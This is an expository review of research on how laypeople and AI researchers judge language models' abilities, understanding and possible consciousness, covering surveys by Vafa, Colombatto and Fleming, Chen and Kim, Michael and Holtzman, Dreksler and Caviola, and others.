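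Vafa and colleagues asked survey participants to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. The participants were English speakers recruited online and not selected for expertise, and they were not told which model they were judging.

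Most randomly chosen pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged, so the survey increasingly used pairs that seemed likely to change them. BERT, a small language model that Vafa and colleagues trained on the survey, could predict from the wording of two questions whether people would revise their estimate, with an AUC of 0.81. It predicted that people were more likely to revise after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). One participant explained, "This question is just math, it should know".

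Such inferences could make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user soon finds out what the first model can do and gives it only arithmetic, which it always gets right. The same user sees the second model solve an advanced problem, assumes it can do all of mathematics, and gives it single-variable calculus as well. The second model can do everything the first can, but it makes more mistakes in use.

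To see whether real models had this problem, they compared eight of them with people's expectations, as estimated by BERT, and varied how much a mistake mattered. When mistakes mattered little, so that a person would use a model whenever it was more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569. When a person would need to be 99% confident, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, behind much weaker models such as Alpaca, which scored 0.392. This is probably because a strong model usually gets the first question right, which leads people to expect more of it, including on questions it then fails.

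This result is well known but narrow. GPT-4 still came first when the required confidence was 90%, and at 99% all eight scores lay within 0.013 of each other. Vafa and colleagues also rescaled each score to adjust for how many questions the model got right and wrong. At the 99% setting, the score therefore mostly reflects how much people doubted the wrong answers, and giving few wrong answers doesn't raise a model's score. The finding is evidence that people can be overconfident about a stronger model's mistakes, but not that anyone would have been better off with Alpaca.

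The survey's findings may also be out of date, because all eight models date from 2024 or earlier and Vafa and colleagues expected people's habits to change as they learned more about what models can do. Nobody appears to have repeated the survey with experts, or with the models of 2026.

In a smaller study, they tested how well the same habit works on people. Participants saw one answer to a chemistry or logic question, without knowing whether a person or a model had given it, and estimated the chance that the same respondent would get another question right. When the respondent was a person, higher estimates went with a higher chance of a correct answer. For models the relationship was much less clear. The study used only two kinds of question and human answers from 15 people, so the result is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that people judge models by a method that works on other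 people.

### Abilities that come in bundles

The method works on people because human abilities occur in familiar combinations. An adult who can explain multivariable calculus can almost certainly add up a bill. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* that employers rely on this when they interview candidates about specialist skills and assume that any adult has the basic abilities to perceive, reason and communicate that the job also requires. Employers can't assume this of an AI system, which may know far more than any candidate and still lack a basic ability. Researchers call such a mixture of strengths and weaknesses *jagged*.

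School exams depend on a similar assumption. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, note that people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake. The paper uses the term *keystone* for a minimal set of questions that people can answer correctly only if they understand the concept. A keystone is guaranteed to work for a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. Otherwise, a model could answer every question correctly and still misunderstand the concept.

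Mancoridis and colleagues tested this on seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example, and about 27% of the time when asked whether something was an example, where guessing would be wrong half the time. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. Newer models have replaced all seven, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. Mancoridis and colleagues also treat it as true by definition that a person who passes the keystone can use the concept, which some teachers would dispute. But with any model, a test designed around human mistakes can miss mistakes that people don't make.

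The idea that a model "knows a subject" can mislead. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models predicted some facts about the cases in a dataset much better than others, and that their apparent expertise in the subject did not explain the difference. So a user who checks that a model predicts one thing well about a group of patients may learn little about how well it predicts another.

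There is good evidence that people project the human pattern of difficulty onto models. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, against 67% for people, but its successes were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard, though the effect was about half as strong as when they were predicting another person. In terms of AUC, they were ranking the problems by a feature that did not predict this model's success.

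This habit affected which tasks people gave to the AI. In another experiment, people solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, for an average success rate of 72%. After 60 rounds with feedback, 34% of participants still chose the AI for everything when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as a plain "black box". Both groups saw the same kind of evidence, so the human-like presentation probably encouraged people to infer general ability from success on hard problems.

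Using human difficulty to predict where a model will fail can be useful. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, examined 32 models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and questions about cities. In almost every case, the models succeeded less often on questions that people considered harder, so someone who ranked the questions by human difficulty would have scored an AUC above 0.5. But they would have been wrong to assume that the models would get the easiest questions right. The models still made mistakes on those, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. These models are also old, and how well human difficulty predicts failure now has to be checked for each model.

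People's expectations of a model differ from their expectations of another person. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered trivia questions on four topics and estimated the scores of either an AI or another person. The AIs and the people had similar strengths and weaknesses by design, but participants more strongly expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the others. Even participants who saw the actual scores after every round continued to expect this. If people believe that AI has this kind of general intelligence, a single success will impress them more coming from an AI than from a person.

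In the more recent *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool that drew diagrams. Participants saw it make one, three or five errors in ten attempts, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. If people were projecting human difficulty onto the tool, errors on easy diagrams should have lowered bids more than errors on complex ones, but the difference was only about a cent and could have been chance.

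Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a jagged tool as long as they can see where it fails. In their study, the errors fell either all on simple diagrams or all on complex ones, and everyday users rarely see such a clear pattern. Errors on simple diagrams lowered participants' general expectations of AI more than errors on complex ones did, but hardly affected their bids. Stated opinions and actual reliance can therefore differ within one study, and a researcher who measures only one may reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

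In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), researchers told participants where a model fails. Participants then got better at predicting failures in some subjects, including sociology and elementary mathematics, but worse in four others.

### Do experts generalise differently?

The evidence on experts is indirect. *SciPredict* (2026), a test in which models predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences, also asked human experts to rate how difficult each question was and how feasible it was to predict the answer. Models did better on the questions that experts rated easier and more feasible, and the experts' ratings predicted the models' accuracy much better than the models' own ratings did. This suggests that subject-matter experts can discriminate to some extent. However, they rated the questions and did not forecast whether a model would succeed, so their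 ratings cannot show whether they were calibrated. Laypeople might also have ranked the questions in much the same order.

Researchers may share the lay habit. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), on using language models in place of experimental participants, warns that when a model answers like a person on one task, researchers may expect human-like performance on related tasks. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to predict what models fail at and why, and that developers may have fixed its example of failure by the time anyone reads about it.

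Prunty and colleagues think that people who know a job are well placed to say what it requires but poorly placed to predict how an AI system will do it. They therefore asked 410 employees to rate how important abilities such as memory and planning were to their work, and measured the AI systems' abilities separately. This approach is sensible, but the study did not test its assumption about what experts are good at.

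How well anyone can judge a model also depends on the model. Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system that fails in a pattern can be more useful than a stronger one that fails erratically, because people can learn when to check the weaker one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) likewise concludes that a model can be very good on average but hard to use well if its reliability varies between tasks in ways users cannot see. An expert working with an erratic model may score worse than a layperson working with a predictable one, so a fair comparison has to give both the same model and tasks.

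## What laypeople credit language models with

Most surveys of laypeople ask about a model's traits, such as whether it can reason, remember or feel. The answers show what laypeople say they believe, but can't show whether they are calibrated. In two studies, researchers also checked whether those beliefs were correlated with taking a model's advice.

The psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming ran the best-known of these surveys in July 2023. They gave 300 Americans, roughly matched to the population in age and gender, a short description of ChatGPT. They then asked them to rate its capacity for phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). A third of the sample chose 1. The University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, announced that two-thirds of people think tools like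 ChatGPT have "some degree of consciousness". Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* went further, reporting that most people believe language models have conscious experiences "just like humans".

### What the two-thirds said

The two-thirds were everyone who chose a number from 2 to 100. Someone who answered 3 because they didn't feel able to rule out consciousness counted the same as someone who answered 95. Caviola (2025, *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*) points out that the median was only 16, so half the sample answered 16 or less. The average was about 26, so at most about a quarter of people could have answered close to 100, and Live Science's phrase "just like humans" can describe only them.

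Answers between the two extremes are also ambiguous. Live Science explained the scale as a measure of confidence, with 100 meaning absolute confidence that ChatGPT was conscious. Colombatto spoke of amounts instead, saying in an interview for Imprint's *Tool or conscious entity?* (2024) that some people attribute "a little bit of consciousness" to ChatGPT and others think it is as conscious as a human. The labels at the ends of the scale allow both readings. An answer of 16 could mean a slim chance that ChatGPT has experiences like ours, or near certainty that it has very faint ones, and respondents probably didn't all mean the same thing.

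Other surveys have used the same scale. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans the question in the summer of 2024. 57% answered above 1, and the median was 6. They suspect the lower figure reflects a difference between the two samples, and doubt that using chatbots had made people more sceptical. In *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, 74% of 1,736 Polish respondents answered above 1, and older and more educated people were slightly more sceptical.

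Fewer people clearly say yes when surveys ask whether an AI could ever have feelings. Caviola cites a survey in which 25% of people thought it possible, 31% were unsure and 44% said never. In the 2023 round of AIMS (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience), a recurring survey of American adults, 38% thought AI sentience possible, 38% were unsure and 24% thought it impossible. Taken literally, all these figures would mean that more people believe ChatGPT is conscious now than believe any AI could be.

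A more likely explanation is that the 100-point scale has no "not sure" option. Respondents who said "possible" or were unsure make up 56% of the first survey and 76% of AIMS, close to the 57% to 74% who rated ChatGPT above the minimum. The samples and questions differ, so the match may be partly coincidence. But it suggests that many people counted as believers would have chosen "not sure" if they could.

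### Less sentient than an ant

Caviola describes a study in which he and Ali Ladak asked participants to imagine an hour-long video call in the year 2200 with a new colleague called Emma, who is warm and seems completely human. Participants then learned that Emma is an AI designed to replicate human psychology, and that experts unanimously agree that it genuinely has feelings. Even so, 70% credited an ant with more "real feelings, emotions, desires, and other internal mental states" than Emma.

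Changing the story made little difference. A year of regular contact raised Emma's average rating slightly, but it stayed below the ant's. When the researchers described Emma as a digital copy of a human brain, or gave it a lifelike robot body, its average only matched the ant's.

People were nearly as hard to persuade in a real conversation. Allen and Caviola had participants play an economic game with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as if it were sentient. Participants could earn more money by "harming" the model, which responded with long descriptions of pain and pleas to stop. Their average rating of its capacity to suffer rose from 9.5 before the game to 15.1 after it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (like a human's). Participants tended to treat the pleas as pretence. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) cites an earlier survey in which signs of emotion and self-reflection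 made a model's dialogue seem conscious more than apparent knowledge did, though people differed in whether a given sign raised or lowered their ratings.

These results are compatible with the headline figure of two-thirds. A respondent who gave Emma 5 and an ant 20 would count as a believer under the rule used for that figure, but as a sceptic in the comparison with the ant. The word "real" may also have encouraged people to distinguish feelings from a good imitation of them.

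Low ratings don't show that laypeople judge well, either. Most experts also doubt that current models have feelings, but Emma's participants kept their doubts even when told that every expert disagreed with them. They may not have accepted that part of the story, or they may have been applying a general rule that machines don't feel, which would give the same answer for any machine.

### Reasoning without thoughts

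People are much more generous about intellectual abilities. Colombatto and colleagues asked their 410 participants to rate ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states, again from 1 to 100. The ten related to intelligence, such as planning, reasoning, knowing and memory, averaged 59, while the ten related to experience, such as happiness, guilt and fear, averaged 12. This pattern predates chatbots. In a 2007 study that Caviola cites, people credited a social robot with about as much capacity for experience as a dead person.

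In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same gap with a longer list of 40 capacities. Participants rated language models on each capacity from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable"). The researchers used statistics to group capacities that tended to get high or low ratings from the same people. The group they called cognitive averaged 4.6, the emotional group 1.75 and the physiological group 1.1.

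One reason may be that people can watch a chatbot plan a holiday or recall what they told it earlier, but can only read its reports of being happy. In Shevlin's terms, planning and memory may be shallow concepts, while happiness may be a deep one.

Chen, Kim and colleagues found that people tend to deny language models some kinds of thinking as well as feeling. The cognitive group included "reasoning about things", "knowing things" and "doing computations", but "having thoughts", "holding beliefs" and "having intentions" fell into the emotional group, along with free will and self-awareness. On their own, these last five capacities averaged only about 2.1 out of 7, while five cognitive ones averaged more than 5. So the typical respondent seems willing to say that a model reasons and knows things but reluctant to say that it has thoughts or beliefs. Many philosophers would find that combination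 odd, since on most accounts knowing something involves believing it. It makes more sense if people use "reasoning" and "knowing" for what a model can do and "thoughts" for an inner life.

This limits what we can learn about understanding from the surveys. Colombatto and colleagues' list did not include understanding, and an average over ten abilities can be high because nearly everyone agrees that a computer has a memory. Since people mean different things by intelligence, nobody can say whether 59 out of 100 is too high or too low.

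### Does using a chatbot change people's minds?

In the 2023 survey, Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more rated it as more conscious. They had expected frequent users to see it as a tool and attribute less consciousness to it. Colombatto told Imprint that using ChatGPT might raise the ratings, but people who already think it is conscious may also be more inclined to use it.

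In the 2024 study, however, Colombatto and colleagues asked separately about chatbots, digital assistants such as Siri, and social AI such as Replika, which offers companionship. Consciousness ratings rose with use of social AI but had no clear relationship with use of chatbots. Higher ratings may therefore go with a particular kind of use or a particular kind of user. Neither survey suggests that everyday experience of chatbots makes people more sceptical.

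### Three videos about the same technology

Surveys can't easily show where people's beliefs come from, so Chen, Kim and colleagues tried to change those beliefs. In November 2024 they recruited 470 American adults who had no programming experience, no degree or job related to computing and, by their own account, at most basic knowledge of AI. The participants were laypeople in AI but didn't represent the general public, since about 94% had at least a bachelor's degree.

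The researchers randomly assigned each person to watch one of three videos or none. The videos lasted under five minutes and had the same narrator, similar graphics and a shared section on how models learn from large amounts of text. Each gave a different kind of explanation, based on Dennett's stances. The first presented language models as machines and explained how they predict the next word. The second presented them as tools, with examples of their uses and advice on writing requests. The third presented them as companions. The narrator said that talking to one was like talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you", and called models "social and intelligent beings".

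Participants then rated the 40 capacities. People who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than everyone else:

| Capacities | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

Half a point on a seven-point scale is a modest change, and most people still rated a model's emotional capacities near the bottom even after hearing about a friend who truly cares. Some participants may also have raised their ratings out of deference to the narrator without being convinced, since the instructions told them to answer from both their prior experience and what they had just learned in the video. However, the effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned.

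The machine video is a small test of Weizenbaum's idea that a program's magic "crumbles away" once someone explains how it works. If he was right, people who learned about next-word prediction from the video should have rated models' capacities lower than people who watched no video, but the researchers found no such reduction. Ratings of emotional capacities were already close to the minimum and could hardly have fallen, but cognitive ratings could have fallen much further.

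The explanation still used some wishful names. The narrator called one stage of the process "context understanding" and said that a mechanism named attention helps the model "pay attention" to clues. "Paying attention" was one of the capacities participants later rated. McDermott might have asked for the same video with more neutral labels. Five minutes of instruction is also far less than a career in the field, so the result provides almost no evidence about people with technical expertise.

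The videos did affect other answers. Participants who watched any video were more confident in their ratings than those who watched none, by about half a point out of seven. The tool video's viewers trusted models' output more than the companion video's viewers did, even though the latter credited models with more intelligence and feeling.

### From opinions to answers

In August 2025 Chen, Kim and colleagues ran a follow-up with 604 new participants, again without a computing background. The companion video had about the same effect as before. Ratings of five cognitive capacities fell from 5.6 to 5.2, although models had improved in the nine months between the studies. The researchers selected the second sample by how often people used language models rather than how much they knew about AI, which may explain part of the fall.

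This time participants also answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. The researchers chose questions with two possible answers on topics few people would know about, such as whether a cockroach or a moon jellyfish went to space first. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and, independently, half contradicted themselves. In one, Theta first said that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and later said that the authorities had banned it. The researchers had asked GPT-4o to write contradictions that a careful reader would catch and a skimmer would miss.

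Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time. This rate ranged from 74% for the tool video to 77% for the companion video, and the differences between videos were not significant. The companion group credited models with richer minds but was not noticeably more likely to follow one.

The machine video, by contrast, did not lower people's attributions but did change how they responded to contradictions. Across all groups, agreement with Theta fell from 85% when its answer was consistent to 62% when it was not. Among people who watched the machine video, it fell from 87% to 57%. The video may have led them to read more closely, or to take the contradictions they noticed more seriously.

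That could not help much in this experiment, because Theta's contradictory answers were right as often as its consistent ones. A participant who rejected every contradictory answer would have rejected as many right answers as wrong ones. In ordinary use it might be better judgement, since a self-contradictory answer is a reason to check.

Among participants who had watched the companion or tool video, those who answered the questions and saw Theta's answers before rating language models gave lower cognitive ratings than those who rated the models first. There was no clear difference across all four groups combined. Theta was also far less reliable than a typical chatbot, so this is weak evidence about how ordinary use affects these ratings.

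Colombatto and colleagues tested the link between attribution and reliance more directly, by comparing each person's ratings with their behavior. The 410 participants decided which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice, and could then change their own. The advice really came from earlier human participants, and it was right 62.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the participants' first answers. When the two disagreed, each must have been right about half the time. Participants switched to the advice in 58% of disagreements, and their final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

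People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often. Those who credited it with more emotion switched slightly less often, and those who thought it more conscious did not switch more often. Yet people who thought it more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general, so a survey that measured only consciousness ratings and stated trust would have given a misleading picture of how people used the advice.

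Even the intelligence ratings could show only who would follow the advice, not whether they would do so when they should. The task was also a quiz about populations, and Colombatto and colleagues suggest that believing a chatbot has emotions might matter more when someone asks it about a relationship or their mental health.

Switching correlated most strongly with how much people trusted ChatGPT's advice on the countries task. The correlation was 0.58, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, compared with 0.41 for trust in ChatGPT's advice in general. But participants reported both kinds of trust at the end of the experiment, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

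## What researchers believe, and how their answers compare with the public's

Laypeople credit language models with a fair amount of intelligence and very little feeling. There is no agreed expert answer to compare these ratings with. In the first survey of researchers on whether a language model could understand language, they split almost exactly in half.

### A field split in half

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle human language. They report the answers of 327 researchers who had each co-authored at least two papers in the field's main conferences and journals in the previous three years. In May and June 2022, these researchers said whether they agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could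 understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed.

The label Michael and colleagues gave the statement, "LMs understand language", is misleading because the statement is about a possible model. Respondents never saw the label. A researcher who thought the models of 2022 understood nothing could still agree with the statement if they expected a much larger model to do better. Anyone who disagreed was ruling out understanding for every text-only model, however large, which is close to what Bender and Koller had argued. So the survey doesn't show what researchers thought of any particular system, and it closed about five months before ChatGPT came out.

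Michael and colleagues left "understand" undefined and asked people to use the word as they thought the field should use it. Many complained that this made the questions harder, but only 3% to 5% rejected any of them as ill-posed.

Agreement rose to 67% when the model could also learn from images or sensors, so roughly one researcher in six seems to have thought that text alone is not enough for understanding but that text plus some contact with the world might be. Only 36% agreed that text-only tests could measure, even in principle, how well a model understands language. At least some of the researchers who thought a text-only model could understand must therefore have doubted that its performance on text would show how much it understood. This doubt is hard to reconcile with an ability-based account of understanding, unless the relevant abilities go beyond reading and writing.

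Respondents also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement. For the statement about text-only models, the average guess was 49%, so researchers knew that the field was divided. Their guesses about other statements were much less accurate. They guessed that 47% would agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did. A single expert's estimate of what the field thinks may therefore be off by 30 percentage points.

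More confident researchers did not guess more accurately. Those who were "completely confident" in their guesses were off by 20.9 percentage points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who were only "slightly confident". The completely confident group was small, at about 16 people or 5% of the sample, and they were judging their colleagues rather than a machine. Still, this is a rare check of AI researchers' confidence against a known answer.

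Among researchers in the United States, 61% agreed that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. Agreement was also higher among men (58%) than women (37%). The overall figure therefore depends heavily on who answered. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main society. On a rough calculation, weighting Americans by their share of the membership would lower overall agreement from 51% to about 45%. Only about 5% of eligible researchers took part, and more than a third of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. The survey is good evidence that the field was divided, but not that it was split exactly in half.

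### Between ants and amoebas

Between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer and colleagues asked 303 researchers from a wider range of fields, including neuroscience and cognitive science, whether current systems based on language models are intelligent. About 29% agreed, but only 3% agreed strongly, while 31% strongly disagreed. About 40% thought that future systems based on similar technology would be intelligent. The survey also asked which animals and machines on a list respondents would call intelligent. Chatbots based on language models came between ants and amoebas.

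So there was a clear sceptical majority, but it was much larger in some groups than in others:

| Group | Share calling current systems intelligent |
|---|---|
| Students | about 56% |
| Postdoctoral researchers | about 48% |
| Senior researchers | about 23% |
| Cognitive scientists | about 45% |
| Researchers who gave their field as AI | about 27% |
| Computational linguists | about 14% |

Researchers' answers also varied with their aims. The 16% who wanted to create intelligent technology were more likely to call current systems intelligent, while those who study or criticise technology's effects on society were more likely to disagree strongly. Both associations were modest, at 0.21 and 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wishful thinking in the first group and hostility to the industry in the second might explain them, or people may choose their work because of what they already believe about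 AI. A survey taken at one time can't show which came first. Researchers who named AI as their field were among the more sceptical.

In this survey, Højer and colleagues gave respondents a checklist of criteria for intelligence and asked them to tick the ones that current systems lack. Only 36% ticked language understanding, "in your definition of this term". Højer and colleagues read this as a change since the even split of 2022, but the two results aren't comparable, because the other 64% didn't necessarily think that models understand language.

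However, the 2022 statement was about what some text-only model could do, while the checklist was about what current systems lack. Respondents who left an item unticked also didn't necessarily think current systems had it. For example, 47% left embodiment unticked, which the survey defined as being situated in a physical environment, although ChatGPT has no body. They may have thought it irrelevant or skipped items they were unsure about, and the same could be true of understanding. Researchers may well have changed their minds between the two surveys, but we can't tell from these figures.

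Comparing items within the checklist is safer. Of the respondents, 59% said that current systems lack reasoning, which the survey defined as logical inference, while only 32% said that they lack the ability to solve problems in a familiar domain. In the month the survey opened, laypeople in Chen, Kim and colleagues' study rated "reasoning about things" among the capacities they most attributed to language models. The two questions are too different to measure the gap between them, but the answers hint that, in late 2024, researchers were more doubtful than laypeople about reasoning in particular.

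It isn't clear that they were right to be, and the systems have changed a great deal since. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt in May 2026, but still describes the science of AI reasoning as far from settled. Such a proof should impress researchers who doubt that models reason because of their failures on hard problems more than those who doubt it because the written steps might not be what produces the answer.

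### What disagreement among experts can show

In 2022, 61% of the American researchers and 31% of the Europeans agreed with the statement about text-only models, and the rest disagreed. If the statement is either true or false, and everyone who answered meant the same thing by it, then most of the researchers in one of the two groups were wrong.

The two groups worked in different places but had met the same standard of expertise, so something other than expertise must have influenced many of the answers. It might be the arguments popular in a particular department, or the kind of linguistics people studied as students. Some of the gap could also come from who chose to respond, since a survey that spreads through Twitter and personal contacts may reach different sorts of people in different places.

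The difference by career stage in the later survey is less clear-cut. The senior researchers, who were more sceptical, may know more. But they may also have formed their views of what networks can do when networks could do very little, and they may use current models less than doctoral students who work with them every day.

However, the researchers may not have been answering the same question, because Michael and colleagues invited each respondent to use their own definition of understanding. Perhaps more Europeans required a connection to the world outside text, while more Americans were satisfied with good performance. In that case both groups could be right, and the gap between them would not show which is better at judging models.

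The later survey makes this reply less convincing, at least for differences between career stages. Students were more than twice as likely as senior researchers to call current systems intelligent. If the two groups meant different things by "intelligent", they would probably have chosen different criteria for it, but they mostly chose the same ones. More than 80% of all respondents selected generalisation, adaptability and reasoning, and Højer and colleagues found no significant differences between fields or occupations. Answers differed by career stage on only two items, which were about having a body and interacting with an environment.

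Researchers who choose the same criterion can still set different standards for it. One may think a model generalises if it can answer new exam questions, while another may require it to handle a kind of problem nobody has written about. Højer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain respondents understood the criteria in the same way. Some respondents also objected to giving a yes-or-no answer. One wrote that language models are more knowledgeable and better at comprehending language than any earlier system, but that no threshold separates the intelligent from the unintelligent.

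Differences in meaning therefore seem likely to explain part of the disagreement, and differences in standards or in beliefs about the models the rest. Comparing the students' and professors' predictions of what a given model will get right would show how large each part is. Neither survey asked for such predictions, and 62% of respondents in the later one doubted that any adequate test of intelligence exists.

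For now, the majority view among researchers is a poor standard for judging the public's answers. A layperson who thinks ChatGPT is intelligent disagrees with most senior researchers but agrees with most students, and the disagreement alone doesn't show that the layperson is overestimating ChatGPT.

### The same questions about experience

A fair comparison requires asking both groups the same questions. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues did this in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), surveying 582 AI researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals and a representative sample of 825 American adults.

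Their questions were about subjective experience, which they defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain. This differs from understanding, since someone could consistently believe that a model understands contract law better than most lawyers but has no subjective experience. The results are relevant to understanding only for people who think understanding requires experience.

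Some respondents estimated the chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by a given date. Everyone also gave the chance that no such system would ever exist. The medians were close:

| Estimated chance | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Such a system exists now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

Other respondents named the year by which the chance would reach a given level. The median researcher and the median member of the public both chose 2030 for a 10% chance and 2050 for a 50% chance. Respondents could not answer "never", which may have made these dates too early. When Dreksler and colleagues combined the two kinds of answer, they found no significant difference between the groups' median forecasts.

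Estimates varied more within each group than between the two groups. The mean estimate for 2024 was about 12% among researchers and 16% among the public, far above the medians, because a minority in each group gave much higher numbers. Being an AI researcher is therefore a very poor predictor of a person's estimate.

Dreksler and colleagues asked explicitly for a probability, and the median answer from the American public was 5%. That low figure helps to interpret the ambiguous two-thirds in Colombatto and Fleming's survey of beliefs about ChatGPT's consciousness. The two surveys used different samples and wording, but the low median is what one would expect if many of the supposed believers were merely unwilling to rule consciousness out.

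Researchers and laypeople both rated their confidence in their forecasts at just over 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. Both also put the chance that people would be able to tell whether an AI had subjective experience at 60%. It seems reasonable that the researchers weren't more confident than laypeople, because training neural networks doesn't give anyone a method for detecting experience, and AI researchers may know little more than laypeople about this question. The close agreement isn't evidence that either group is right, because nobody can check the estimates yet.

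Dreksler and colleagues asked researchers and the public whether an AI could match human performance at various tasks without having subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to match humans as a therapist or a judge, or at writing a complex book. There was no task for which most researchers thought so.

This matters because it links an untestable belief to a testable one. Suppose a person thinks that therapy requires feelings and that chatbots have none. They should predict that a chatbot will be a bad therapist. If its patients then recover as often as a good human therapist's do, the person has to conclude that therapy doesn't need feelings, that the chatbot has them, or that whatever helped the patients was not really therapy. A researcher who treats performance and experience as separate questions doesn't face this choice and can simply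 look at the results. That makes it easier to predict performance well, but the researcher still has to know what the chatbot can do.

Some members of the public may also have been expressing a view about who ought to judge. A person might accept that a machine could reach the same verdicts as a good judge and still think that whoever sends people to prison should be able to feel what that means. A machine's high score on a legal test would not be evidence against that view.

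The groups differed much more on policy than on forecasts. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI systems with subjective experience, compared with 17% of researchers, and 66% wanted immediate government regulation of such systems, compared with 41% of researchers. Both groups expected these systems at about the same time, so the dates can't explain the difference. The public was more likely to think that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity (59%, compared with 46% of researchers). A ban would also put researchers out of jobs, or at least force them to redirect their work.

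### Hopes are not ratings of ability

The best-known comparison of experts and the public is mainly about whether AI will be good for people. In surveys of American adults and AI experts conducted in 2024, Pew Research Center (2025) found experts far more positive than the public about AI's potential, including its effect on jobs. But both groups wanted more personal control over AI and worried that the government would do too little to oversee it. Experts also differed among themselves, and the men were more optimistic than the women.

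Experts' greater optimism about AI doesn't show that they credit it with more ability than the public does. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed Pew's findings in an interview with Wiblin, whose summary describes a "night and day" gap between the public and AI insiders. The public's fears include that AI will weaken basic human abilities and that nobody will be able to control it. A person who is afraid of losing control of AI probably thinks it is very capable, or soon will be. Someone who is relaxed about it may think it is powerful but safe, or too weak to be dangerous. Højer and colleagues also point out that Pew didn't ask people how they define AI, so an expert may have been thinking of a system for designing drugs and a layperson of a customer service chatbot.

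### Similar views of the present, different views of 2030

The most recent comparison did include questions about ability. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report August 2026 surveys of 10,980 American adults and 1,334 employees of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They chose the employees as people who build and use the most advanced AI every day.

According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a detailed summary in Korean, respondents saw eight tasks, ranging from writing an everyday email to making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. For each task, they predicted when AI would be able to do it as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any employer would use it. These predictions about ability are much easier to check than claims about whether AI is "intelligent".

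Anthropic's staff and American adults gave similar answers about what AI can do now but disagreed about the future. 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults.

That gap would be wider if the public percentages included undecided people. The public could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question, but Sacher and colleagues left them out of the percentages. Counting them would lower the share of adults who expected such a discovery to between 31% and 34%. Staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip a question. When the polling company repeated the question with 7,613 adults in September, the public figure was 44%, up five points in about a month.

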